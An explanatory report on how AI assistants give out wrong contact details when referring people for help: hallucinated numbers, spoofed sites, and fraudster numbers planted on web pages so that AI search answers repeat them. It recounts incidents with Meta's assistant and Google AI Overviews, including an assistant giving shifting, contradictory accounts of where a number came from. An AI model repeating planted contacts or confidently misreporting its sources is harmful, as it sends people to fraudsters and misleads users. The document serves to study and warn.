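# Hallucinated, spoofed and poisoned contact details when AI systems refer people for help

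## How AI systems come to give out contact details

People bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude problems that software cannot solve, such as a cancelled flight, an eviction notice or a friend who has stopped breathing. The assistant often replies with a referral, an answer that directs the person to an organisation and gives a way to reach it. A referral's contact detail is the phone number, email address, web address or payment address it contains. Many referrals name an established organisation, meaning one with a public record of doing what it claims, such as a registered charity, a public agency or a known company. A referral can name the right organisation but give the wrong contact detail, which may put the person in touch with a fraudster.

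The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes losses of this kind. According to its entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, fraudulent customer-support numbers appeared repeatedly in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Callers reported lost money and unauthorised charges after they gave sensitive information to people posing as company staff. This evidence is thin because an AI system wrote the OECD's summary, which doesn't give the number of victims or indicate how often the harm occurs.

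### Two routes into an answer

A phone number can enter an answer from the model's training, or from a page that the system fetches when the question comes in.

A language model continues text one token at a time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a token as a word or a piece of a word. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting it until it predicts the next token well. This process does not store phone numbers in a table beside their owners' names. A national emergency number occurs so often and so consistently in the training text that the model will almost always reproduce it. A small county charity's number may have occurred on only three pages. From those pages, the model may retain little more than the pattern that the charity's name goes with a certain town, the town has a certain area code, and some more digits follow. When asked for the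 number, the model still produces a likely continuation, with the right length and often the right area code.

Readers can't correct a wrong digit in a phone number by looking at it, as they can a misspelt word, because the wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one. An AI model's training also stops on some date, and a number that was correct then may now belong to someone else.

The other route is retrieval, in which an AI system searches the web or a database and writes its answer from what it finds. OpenAI describes a process in which the model writes a message to a tool, such as a browser, the tool's output goes into the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. That conversation may now include the charity's own contact page, so the model can copy the number instead of reconstructing it. If the page is right, this removes much of the guesswork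 and most of the risk that the number is out of date. But a web search can also return pages published by anyone, so the number's accuracy now depends on who wrote the page.

The person asking often cannot tell the two routes apart, because the sentence giving the number reads the same either way. A link beside the number suggests that retrieval took place, but the person has to open it to check whether the page contains the number.

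### Hallucinated, spoofed and poisoned contacts

A hallucinated contact is a contact detail that a language model produces without a supporting source. Suppose a tenant asks for the number of Quellmoor Tenants' Aid, an imaginary housing charity, and the assistant answers without searching. It gives the correct area code followed by six digits that no page has ever connected with the charity, and the tenant reaches a tyre shop. No one intended to deceive her, but she loses time, which can matter a great deal if bailiffs are due that day. Retrieval does not rule out such errors, because the model can copy a number from the wrong line of a genuine page, and the page then does not support it as Quellmoor's number. An invented web address carries a further risk, because anyone can register the domain if it is not already taken.

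A spoofed contact is a number, site or address made to look as if it belongs to a real organisation. Here a fraudster copies Quellmoor's logo and photographs onto a site whose address differs from the charity's by one letter, and puts his own phone number at the top. The charity's official domain, the web domain it controls, is still correct, but the tenant has landed on the fraudster's site instead.

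A poisoned contact is a false contact detail planted where search engines or AI systems will collect it. Here the fraudster posts Quellmoor's name with his own number on public pages that accept contributions from anyone, rather than building a site. An assistant searching for the charity's emergency line finds text that matches the question and includes the number in its answer. SEO poisoning, the manipulation of search rankings so that harmful pages appear near the top, makes the assistant more likely to find the planted number. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will select and repeat it, can have the same effect, though honest businesses also have reasons to use it.

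A contact can be both spoofed and poisoned, because "spoofed" describes what it imitates and "poisoned" describes how it gets into an answer. A copy of Quellmoor's site is both if its maker has pushed it up the search rankings. For prevention, the most important distinction is whether a contact has a source. A developer who requires a source for every number will stop many hallucinated contacts, but the requirement does little against poisoned ones, which already have a source.

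### Why an assistant refers people at all

The reason for some referrals is obvious. A person with chest pains needs an ambulance, and a passenger who wants a refund needs the company that holds the money. The reason is less obvious when a stranger asks for help and gives a personal story. For example, someone writes that her landlord is evicting her tonight, that she has two children and that she needs 300 pounds. The story may be true, or it may be a script that the sender has tried on many charities. An assistant usually has only the message to judge by.

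Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves or their intentions, as Askell and Carlsmith accept in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Staff at a housing charity can check someone's account by asking to see the notice and ringing the landlord. They may also have a hardship fund, and they are accountable for mistakes. A referral therefore moves the decision to people who can check the facts and act on them. An honest person has to make a phone call, while a dishonest one gains very little, since the charity will ask the questions that the assistant could not settle.

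Askell and Carlsmith also recommend imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, then choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Their example is about dangerous mixtures of household chemicals, but the exercise also applies to pleas for help. Among 1,000 people who send the eviction story, some are desperate and some are lying, and a referral helps the first group without giving money to the second. If the assistant gives all 1,000 the same wrong number, the error does the most harm to the people who really need help.

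One argument against referring people too readily is that an assistant can use a referral to get rid of someone. Askell and Carlsmith worry that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even where this does not serve the person, would teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They let a user who only wants to vent switch off suggestions of professional help, so long as there are no signs of risk. However, an assistant may misjudge what a user needs. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested Claude on sensitive topics that teenagers raise. It credited Claude with offering crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, but concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer.

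### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things that Claude should do by default, whatever the operator (the company or person that builds a product on Claude) instructs. Claude should refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life. It should also tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If an airline restricts its Claude-based chatbot to questions about baggage, the chatbot should still direct a passenger who describes an overdose to emergency help.

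In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to giving people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, and encourages but does not require outside developers who build on its models to do the same. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also extended its guidance on self-harm in that edition to cover signs of delusion and mania. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals when a credible risk arises. In announcing those principles, OpenAI added that the model should urge these users to contact emergency services or crisis resources if the risk is imminent. The notes also list a revision of 18 August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be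 clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI says ChatGPT refers people who express an intent to harm themselves to real-world resources, which the company said it had begun to localise for the United States and Europe. It also says it trains its models to direct these users to crisis helplines, but that in rare cases a model may not behave as intended. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) also mentions connecting people with someone they trust. Anthropic says it uses a classifier, a small model that scans conversations, to trigger a crisis banner on Claude's website. The helplines in the banner come from a vetted directory, not from the model's own text.

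These are aims, and OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. The rules on emergencies cover when an assistant should refer someone, but not where the phone number comes from. A wrong helpline number is the same sort of error as an incorrect medication dosage, which OpenAI gives as an example of "execution errors" in its list of risks. The remedies it proposes include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

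Poisoned contacts fit these rules less well. By default, OpenAI gives tool outputs no authority, so a model should ignore commands on web pages, though it may treat relevant outputs as having implicit authority where that matches what the user wants. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to treat instructions in search results as information. These rules protect against commands meant to take control of the assistant, but a false phone number contains no command and is presented as the fact the user asked for. The constitution's advice to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites is more relevant. It should help when the number is on a shabby page, but much less when fraudsters have planted airline numbers on university and government websites.

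### The four claims in every referral

A referral looks like one piece of information. It makes four claims, and each of them can be false while the ones before it are true:

1. The organisation exists.
2. It offers this kind of help.
3. The contact detail belongs to it.
4. Whoever answers acts for it.

When an AI system chooses an established organisation, there is good evidence that the organisation exists and offers the help in question. Quellmoor Tenants' Aid, if it were real, would have annual accounts, press coverage and an entry in a charity register, the public list of charities that a regulator or tax authority keeps. But the existence of these records is not evidence that a particular phone number belongs to the charity. Even a correct contact detail doesn't prove who will answer. An intruder who has taken over the charity's email account can reply to messages sent to its genuine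 address.

The dependence can be written as a product. Let E, H, C and A stand for the four claims in the order of the list. The probability that the referral is sound is then

P(E) × P(H given E) × P(C given E and H) × P(A given E, H and C).

As an example with made-up values, suppose the last two factors are 0.90 and 0.98. For an obscure organisation, with 0.90 and 0.80 as the first two, the product is about 0.64. For a famous one, with 0.999 and 0.97, it is about 0.85. The choice of organisation therefore matters a good deal, but even complete certainty about the organisation and its services would only raise the product to 0.88. Any further gain has to come from evidence about the contact detail and the person who answers.

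A famous organisation's number appears more often in training text, which makes an AI system less likely to hallucinate a wrong one. But fame also attracts imitators, who gain more by posing as an organisation that many people want to call. The net effect on the risk of giving out a wrong number could go either way, and it probably differs between a national emergency line, whose number most people know, and an airline with a dozen regional offices.

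### Why a good name makes a false contact more convincing

A cautious person who receives a referral may look the organisation up. She finds that Quellmoor has housed families for thirty years and feels safer about dialling. Her check was sound, but it tested the wrong thing. In terms of probability, a piece of evidence changes the odds that a number is genuine by the ratio

P(evidence, if the number is genuine) ÷ P(evidence, if the number is false).

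If a fraudster uses a real charity's name, the charity will pass inspection whether the phone number is genuine or false. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the inspection barely changes the odds that the number is genuine. Finding the same number on the charity's official domain would be much better evidence, because a false number would seldom appear there.

The victim's trust in the organisation continues after the call connects. Much advice about fraud concerns unexpected calls, but here the victim placed the call herself and expects questions. A real airline needs a booking reference and may need a card number, and a real housing charity will ask about income and rent arrears, so requests that would alarm her if they came from a stranger sound like ordinary procedure. The callers in the OECD entry gave sensitive information to people they took for company representatives, as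 they would have had to do with real ones.

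## A private person's number given for a train company

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst was trying to get from Saddleworth to Manchester by train. He asked the AI assistant in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, for the customer support number of the train operator, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of James Gray, a property executive in Oxfordshire who had nothing to do with the railway.

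The Guardian first reported the exchange. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classes it as a malfunction that violated Gray's privacy. Two secondary write-ups retell the Guardian's story but leave unclear whether Smethurst called the number. In *Meta’s Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake*, he calls it and Gray answers. In *Meta’s AI Is Handing Out Random Phone Numbers to Strangers*, he confronts the assistant about a number that looked like a private one, which he could have noticed without calling.

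The assistant's explanation changed as Smethurst pressed it. It said first that the number was fictional, then that it had "mistakenly pulled" the number from a database, and then that it had generated a random number in the British format. These replies cannot all be right, since a number copied from a database is not random. None of them is good evidence of where the number came from, because a language model has no log it can check. The assistant produced the explanations in the same way as the number, as likely continuations of the conversation, which by then included a user's complaint.

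Meta told the Guardian that it trains the assistant on licensed and publicly available data, not on people's private conversations or the numbers they use to register for WhatsApp. It also said that Gray's number was publicly available online and began with the same five digits as TransPennine's customer service number. If Meta is right, the assistant did not take the number from WhatsApp's user records. It may have made up a number that happened to be Gray's, or repeated one that was published beside his name.

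### Digits that follow no rule

A model can add numbers in a sum it has never seen, because addition follows a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast facts that follow from a rule with arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Their examples of arbitrary facts include references to articles and statements about who ate what, when and where. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, a model usually has no way to tell the true version from a false one.

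Phone numbers are almost entirely arbitrary. Someone who knows the numbers of 999 branches of a charity still can't infer the number of the thousandth. Beyond the area code, the digits depend on which numbers a phone company had free when the branch opened. In the United States, seven digits follow the area code, and the first cannot be 0 or 1, which leaves eight million possibilities. A model that gets the area code and the next three digits right still has 10,000 numbers to choose from.

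The theory can allow for a partial pattern such as an area code. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, describes a version of Kalai and Vempala's result in which an unseen statement's chance of being true may differ from the average by a factor of up to r. Across all possible phone numbers, r would be large, because a number with the wrong area code is very unlikely to be right. Among numbers with the right area code, r would be close to 1, so the area code does little to identify the correct number.

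### Facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this work to question-answering models that can decline to answer. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. It turns a language model into a judge by counting answers the model rates as likely as valid and the rest as errors. It then shows that the model's error rate when writing answers must be at least roughly twice the judge's error rate. When no pattern connects a question to its answer and the training data do not contain the answer, the judge cannot reliably tell valid answers from errors, so the model must also make errors.

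To put a number on this, the authors set up a simplified world with the following assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independent of every other question's answer.
- The training text gives either that correct answer or "I don't know", and never a wrong answer.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The questions that people later ask have the same distribution as the questions in the training text.

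A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. It matters because singletons can be used to estimate how much a sample has missed, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 300 of them belong to species she has recorded only once, the estimated chance that her next bird will be of a species she hasn't recorded is 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

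Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For phone numbers, E is so large that the second term hardly matters. The third term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks slowly as N grows.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. For a language model, δ compares the total probability the model gives to answers it rates as likelier than 1/E with those answers' total probability in the training text. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If the model gave all of those answers too much or too little probability, rescaling their probabilities by a single factor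 would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model toward such improvements.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. But it would give that reply far more probability than the training text does, so δ would be large and the formula would not guarantee any errors. The theorem therefore concerns models that imitate text in which people usually answer with confidence, and does not make errors inevitable for every possible system. When such a model is asked about an office absent from its training data, it tends to answer just as confidently, and with millions of possible answers, the one it gives is almost certainly wrong.

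The paper also shows that the bound is close to the best possible, because some efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most sr plus 13/√N.

### A thousand local offices

As a rule of thumb, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. By the same reasoning, if a national advice service has 1,000 local offices and the phone numbers of 300 appear only once, the model would get at least 30% of the offices' numbers wrong.

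That figure depends on how often the other 700 numbers appear, which the example omits. The theorem divides the number of singletons by the number of training examples, not by the number of offices.

| How often the other 700 numbers appear | Training examples | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|
| 350 appear twice, 350 never | 1,000 | 30% |
| All appear twice | 1,700 | 18% |
| All appear ten times | 7,300 | 4% |

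Even in the top row, the 30% is best read as the error rate to expect in a large body of data with the same proportions, not as a guarantee. With N at 1,000, the term that allows for chance is about 2.4, so the minimum error rate is 0.30 minus 2.4, a negative number that rules nothing out. For a singleton rate of 30%, the formula only starts to guarantee any errors at around 125,000 examples. If calibration is perfect, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% at a million examples and about 28% at 100 million.

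The model may have memorised some or all of those 300 offices' numbers, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. It has to guess for the 350 offices in the top row, whose numbers it has never seen. The singletons are useful for estimating the size of that unseen group, and here the estimate of 30% is fairly close to the true share of 35%.

The theorem's hardest assumption to accept is that people ask about the well-known offices ten times as often, which is partly why the error rate in the bottom row looks low. Real callers may not behave like that. A tenant in a small town needs that town's office, even if its number rarely appears on the web, and an average across all questions would hide how badly the model does on hers. Real training text also contains wrong and outdated numbers, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their bound.

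### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues stress that a developer could prevent hallucination by giving a system a database of answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have gone through pretraining and nothing more. The assistants people use also go through post-training, in which developers try to make them helpful and accurate, but which can worsen their calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the assistant in WhatsApp.

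"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because of how the field grades them. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined, nine mark each answer as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. If a model knows the first six digits of an American phone number and guesses the last four, it has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Its expected score is therefore 0.0001, compared with zero for saying it doesn't know.

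Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and the guessed phone number has an expected score of almost minus nine, so abstaining is clearly better.

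The scheme would only help if developers adopted it in the tests they care about most. It also treats all mistakes on a question as equally bad, although a wrong number for a suicide helpline is worse than one for a pizzeria. The paper acknowledges that penalties would ideally reflect real harm but considers this impractical, because the harm depends on the application and the user. It also notes that a model can signal uncertainty by leaving out a detail. An assistant asked about TransPennine Express could have given the company's web address without a phone number.

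Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucination, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search doesn't find the number, grading that rewards guesses still encourages the model to guess.

### The chance that an invented number is live

An invented number does less harm if nobody has it, because the caller hears a recorded message and looks elsewhere. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone numbering in the United States, collects data that allow a rough estimate of how often invented numbers are unassigned.

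According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), carriers had assigned 53.1% of the numbers they held to end users at the end of 2024. The share was 79.7% for mobile carriers, 38.0% for the long-established local phone companies and 30.7% for internet telephone providers. If a randomly guessed number is one that a carrier holds, it therefore has a slightly better than even chance of belonging to someone, or about four in five if the carrier is a mobile one.

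These percentages leave out ranges that no carrier holds yet, so a model that invents all seven digits after the area code will reach someone less often. If, hypothetically, 60% of its guesses fell within ranges that carriers hold, the chance would be 0.60 × 0.531, or about 32%. Rural states have lower assignment rates than urban ones, so a wrong number for a charity in a remote county is slightly less likely to ring. The FCC also warns that some large carriers misreport numbers they have passed on to other companies, so the true share in use may differ somewhat.

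Many helplines use toll-free numbers, and an invented toll-free number is more likely to be live. The FCC counted more than 43 million working toll-free numbers across seven prefixes. If each prefix allows eight million numbers, about 77% of the 56 million possible numbers work. A toll-free number usually leads to a business, so the caller would be less likely to disturb someone at home but could still spend time explaining an urgent problem to the wrong company.

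The figures do not show exactly how often a person would answer the phone, because a firm with a switchboard may hold hundreds of numbers and mobile subscribers often ignore unknown callers. The figures are also American, and Smethurst's case was British. Still, the assistant gave him a mobile number, and if British mobile ranges are anywhere near as full as American ones, most invented mobile numbers would belong to somebody.

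### Invention and repetition

Reports of chatbots giving out private numbers have continued since the WhatsApp case. In May 2026 Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review wrote about people who had received calls from strangers after chatbots gave out their numbers. Her article covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how people can use chatbots to find other people's personal information. Eiger's lab, the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, notes the coverage in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a test that one of the technology site's reporters ran on himself after Guo's article appeared. ChatGPT produced an address and a phone number that had both been his but were out of date.

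ChatGPT repeated those details from real personal data, either in its training or on a page it had retrieved, rather than inventing them. A repeated number can bring its owner call after call and may come with their name or home address, whereas an invented number belongs to someone only by accident, and the next user will probably get a different one.

Something similar happened to Rob Price, a reporter at Business Insider, when people from several countries added him to a WhatsApp group and began asking him questions in Spanish. He eventually learned from their screenshots that they had saved his number as "Meta AI", and that the assistant had been giving it out. Futurism, which retold his story, found no explanation for the error. Most likely the assistant was repeating a published number, since Price, like many reporters, had posted his so that sources could reach him. If the assistant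 had invented a number for each user, two users would almost never have received the same one.

It is harder to tell whether Gray's number was invented or repeated from the web. If 2% of the mobile numbers in the relevant range appear on public web pages, an invented number would match a published one about 2% of the time, while a repeated number always would. Meta's statement that Gray's number was public would then favour repetition by 50 to 1. But if "publicly available" includes sites that collect and sell people's contact details, half of all numbers might qualify, and the ratio would fall to 2 to 1.

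The five shared digits suggest that both explanations could be partly true. The assistant might have begun correctly with the opening digits of TransPennine's number, then continued with the rest of another number it had seen with the same opening. Meta has published nothing that confirms this, but it would account for both facts the company gave.

In either case Smethurst received a hallucinated contact, because no source listed the number as TransPennine's, but the two cases need different remedies. A model that gives no number when its confidence is low will invent fewer of them, but it may have high confidence in a private number that appeared many times in its training data. To stop a model repeating private numbers, developers have to keep personal details out of the training data or block them in answers. A crude block would also remove the published numbers of small charities that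 use a volunteer's mobile.

An outdated number may also reach a stranger whose details were never in the training data, because carriers can reassign numbers that customers give up. A US carrier must first keep a residential number out of use for at least 45 days, but no more than 90. For a business number, the maximum is a year.

### Fraudsters and hallucinated numbers

Gray was not a fraudster, and a caller who reached him would have lost only a little time. The same kind of error would be much more dangerous if the number belonged to a criminal.

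An earlier case involving Meta comes close to this. Dave Gaudreau, a Canadian who needed help from Facebook, asked the Meta AI chatbot in Messenger, which assured him that a phone number run by fraudsters was a legitimate Facebook support line. Meta offers users no telephone support, so no number could have been correct. Gaudreau told his story to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* reported it in Germany. The fraudsters already had the line when the chatbot gave Gaudreau this assurance, rather than acquiring a number that a model had invented.

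None of these reports documents anyone acquiring a hallucinated phone number for fraud. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim couldn't tell how the person who answered got the number. It is probably rarer than the registration of invented web addresses, though. An invented address usually contains the organisation's name, so different users may well receive the same one, whereas invented digits tend to vary between answers, as Kalai's three wrong birthdays did. This variation gives only partial protection, since the assistant gave Price's number to many people, and a criminal who held a number like that would receive their calls without having to advertise it.

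## A false cruise line number in Google's AI Overview

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, called a number that already belonged to a fraudster. He was preparing for a European holiday and needed a shuttle to his cruise ship. He looked for Royal Caribbean's customer service number in the company's app, couldn't find it and turned to Google. The Washington Post interviewed him for *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the fullest account of what followed.

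Rivlin searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. He told the Post that the AI Overview highlighted the number he called. The man who answered knew what Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked people up. This helped to convince Rivlin, though an impostor can probably look up these details as easily as an employee can. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the man explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details.

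The charge came through under a company name Rivlin didn't recognise. Two more charges appeared the next day, and he realised he had been tricked. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

The Post's reporter then searched for the number with Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research company Near Media, who had seen Rivlin's video about the call on Facebook. They found that Google and ChatGPT both gave it as the customer service number for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. Rival companies are unlikely to share a helpline, so this is good evidence that the number was false. It also suggests that the contact was poisoned rather than hallucinated, since two systems would rarely invent the same number. OpenAI told the Post that many of the web pages ChatGPT had cited for the number appeared to be gone, and that ChatGPT's answers can take time to update after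 a page disappears.

### Google's response

A Google spokesman said that AI Overviews and search results do well at directing people to official customer service information for common types of searches. He said Google had "taken action" on several of the false numbers the Post had identified and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these".

He gave no figures for either claim. Royal Caribbean is a very large cruise line, so searches for its phone number must be common. Rivlin's search may have been rare because it ended with "24 hours usa", which people tend to add when they need an answer immediately. If Google's results are weaker for such searches, the problem affects the people least able to wait.

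Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told the Post that people would be safer if Google showed no AI Overview when they search for a business's number. She and Blumenthal also want Google to take numbers only from its databases of vetted information. Blumenthal had found a weakness in one such database a year earlier. *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024) reported that he and some collaborators tried to change the phone number in the Google listing of a laptop repair business he controlled. Google displayed the bogus number after their third attempt, and the exercise took about 22 minutes. Restricting AI Overviews to a database would therefore help only to the extent that Google keeps false numbers out of it.

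### Who lost money

Accounts differ on how much money Rivlin lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* reports $768 in fraudulent charges. The Post reported that he agreed to pay $768 for a shuttle he believed was real, and gave no amounts for the two later charges. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions unauthorised purchases without giving a sum. Rivlin wrote on Facebook that he "spotted the fraud just in time".

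These versions are consistent if the bank reversed all three charges, in which case Rivlin lost nothing. But the Post does not make clear whether the reversal covered the first payment. Only Rivlin's word supports the claim that the number came from an AI Overview, though it is easy to believe because the Post found the same number in Google.

Android Authority's report on Southwest Airlines is less detailed, and identifies no victim or actual payment. It retells a post by a Reddit user who searched for how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest booking and found a scam number in the AI Overview. According to the user, the people on the line try to charge callers hundreds of dollars to change the ticket. The article also mentions a Reddit user who had the same trouble with British Airways, and another who complained in July 2025 that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to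 his client, an unrelated business. The last error apparently involved no fraud.

The Swiggy report, which Android Central took from the technology site Digital Trends, began as a second-hand account by a Reddit user in Bengaluru. A friend's order from Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, had not arrived, so the friend searched for a customer care number and called the one Google gave. The supposed agent asked the friend to share their phone screen and accept a request on UPI, India's instant payment system, where accepting a request sends money. The friend later found out that Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat. Android Central says the callers in the reports nearly lost money, but it gives no sum for this one.

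An earlier case with a large loss shouldn't be counted as one caused by an AI Overview, because the reports describe ordinary search results. According to Business Today's *Elderly man tries to call Swiggy call center* (2024), a 65-year-old looked for Swiggy's number after his breakfast failed to arrive and found one through what the report calls a simple Google search. Fraudsters gained remote access to his phone and took 3 lakh rupees (300,000) from his credit card. His son, who made the story public, wondered why such numbers rank among Google's top results, according to NDTV's *Influencer claims elderly father lost Rs 3 lakhs*.

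### One answer in place of a list

The fraud is older than the AI Overview. In August 2024, Ovide found apparent impostor numbers for Delta Air Lines and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the "People also ask" section of Google's results. The warning signs included odd fonts and, under each number, a website that belonged to neither company. The correct numbers also appeared at the top of the same page, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

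An AI Overview can remove all of these signs. Google's system rewrites what it finds in one clean style, which gets rid of the odd fonts, and shows the source website as a less visible link beside the answer. If the answer gives only one number, the reader has nothing to compare it with. On a phone, she can tap the number and be talking to someone within seconds, whereas someone who opens a search result sees the page first and may notice that its address is wrong or that the number is in a forum post.

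AI summaries still link to their sources, and Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 88% of the summaries in its sample cited three or more. But a fraudster can post the same false number in several places, so multiple links may look like corroboration when they are no better evidence than one.

Pew also found that 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. Rivlin's search had nine words. A person who types out her whole problem is therefore much more likely to get a written answer than one who types only "Delta".

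None of this proves that AI Overviews have made the fraud more common. Ovide mentions a man who lost $100,000 in 2024 after calling a number that a Google listing gave for Coinbase. She also says Google does not say how often bogus listings cost people money. Nobody outside the company can compare ordinary results with AI Overviews without that figure for both.

### Where the 8% comes from

The missing warning signs would matter less if most people checked the number before dialling. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an explainer for marketers, cites "one study" for the claim that just 8% of people double-check facts in AI search answers. It doesn't name the study, but the claim closely matches a survey reported in Martin's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025), whose full title includes "Only 8% Always Check Sources".

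Exploding Topics, a website about trends, ran the survey. It belongs to Semrush, which sells tools for raising a brand's visibility in AI answers. The survey recruited 1,115 American adults, dropped those who had not noticed an increase in AI-generated content, and asked the remaining 1,027 ten questions about AI. When asked how often they follow the links in AI Overviews, 7.71% said always, 10.97% said usually, and more than 40% said rarely or never.

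The 8% are people who say they *always* click, and the survey had no question about whether they compared any fact with the page they opened. The figure excludes anyone who clicks only when the answer matters, for instance before giving out a card number. The group is also small, at just under 80 people. Oddly, about 63% of them also said they always trust AI Overviews, compared with 8.5% of all respondents. Perhaps checking had reassured them, or perhaps some respondents chose "always" throughout.

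Pew's evidence is better because it recorded what people did. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app for this purpose. The app recorded 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew had a scraping service repeat each search in April, and 12,593 of them (18%) produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

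This second 8% is a share of visits, unrelated to the first, and it counts clicks on ordinary results rather than on the summary's sources. The gap between 8% and 15% may overstate the effect of the summaries, since the searches that trigger them differ from those that don't, and a summary collected in April may not have appeared in March. The 1% is harder to dismiss, but it covers searches of every kind, including many where a wrong answer would do no harm.

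Pew's categories also don't isolate the behaviour that matters most here, which is calling a number straight from the summary. Pew counted a browsing session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which happened on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without. That group would include people who dialled a number from the summary as well as people who got their answer and put the phone away.

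Other surveys give higher figures. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers several countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, and 37% said they sometimes do. F-Secure, which sells security software, asked about chatbots in its *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026). About 30% of respondents said they regularly check the answers, although nearly 90% accepted that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

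The evidence supports a weaker claim than the popular one. Many people say they check at least sometimes, but the people Pew observed almost never opened a summary's sources. None of these studies looked at phone numbers. People might be more careful when they expect to pay someone, but they might also be less careful. A specialist quoted by AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that something has usually gone wrong when people look up a support number, and that they are anxious and working quickly.

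### How often the number is wrong

The cases so far show that AI systems can give out a fraudster's number, but not how often they give out a wrong one. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tried to measure this in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase, the American bank. Seer asked seven AI systems 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The systems were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The answers included a phone number 91% of the time.

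Seer then measured accuracy in three ways:

- 27% of the numbers matched the company's Google Business Profile, the listing that Google displays for a business.
- Where the system cited a page, the number appeared on that page 93% of the time.
- 64% of the numbers appeared on one of the company's own customer service pages.

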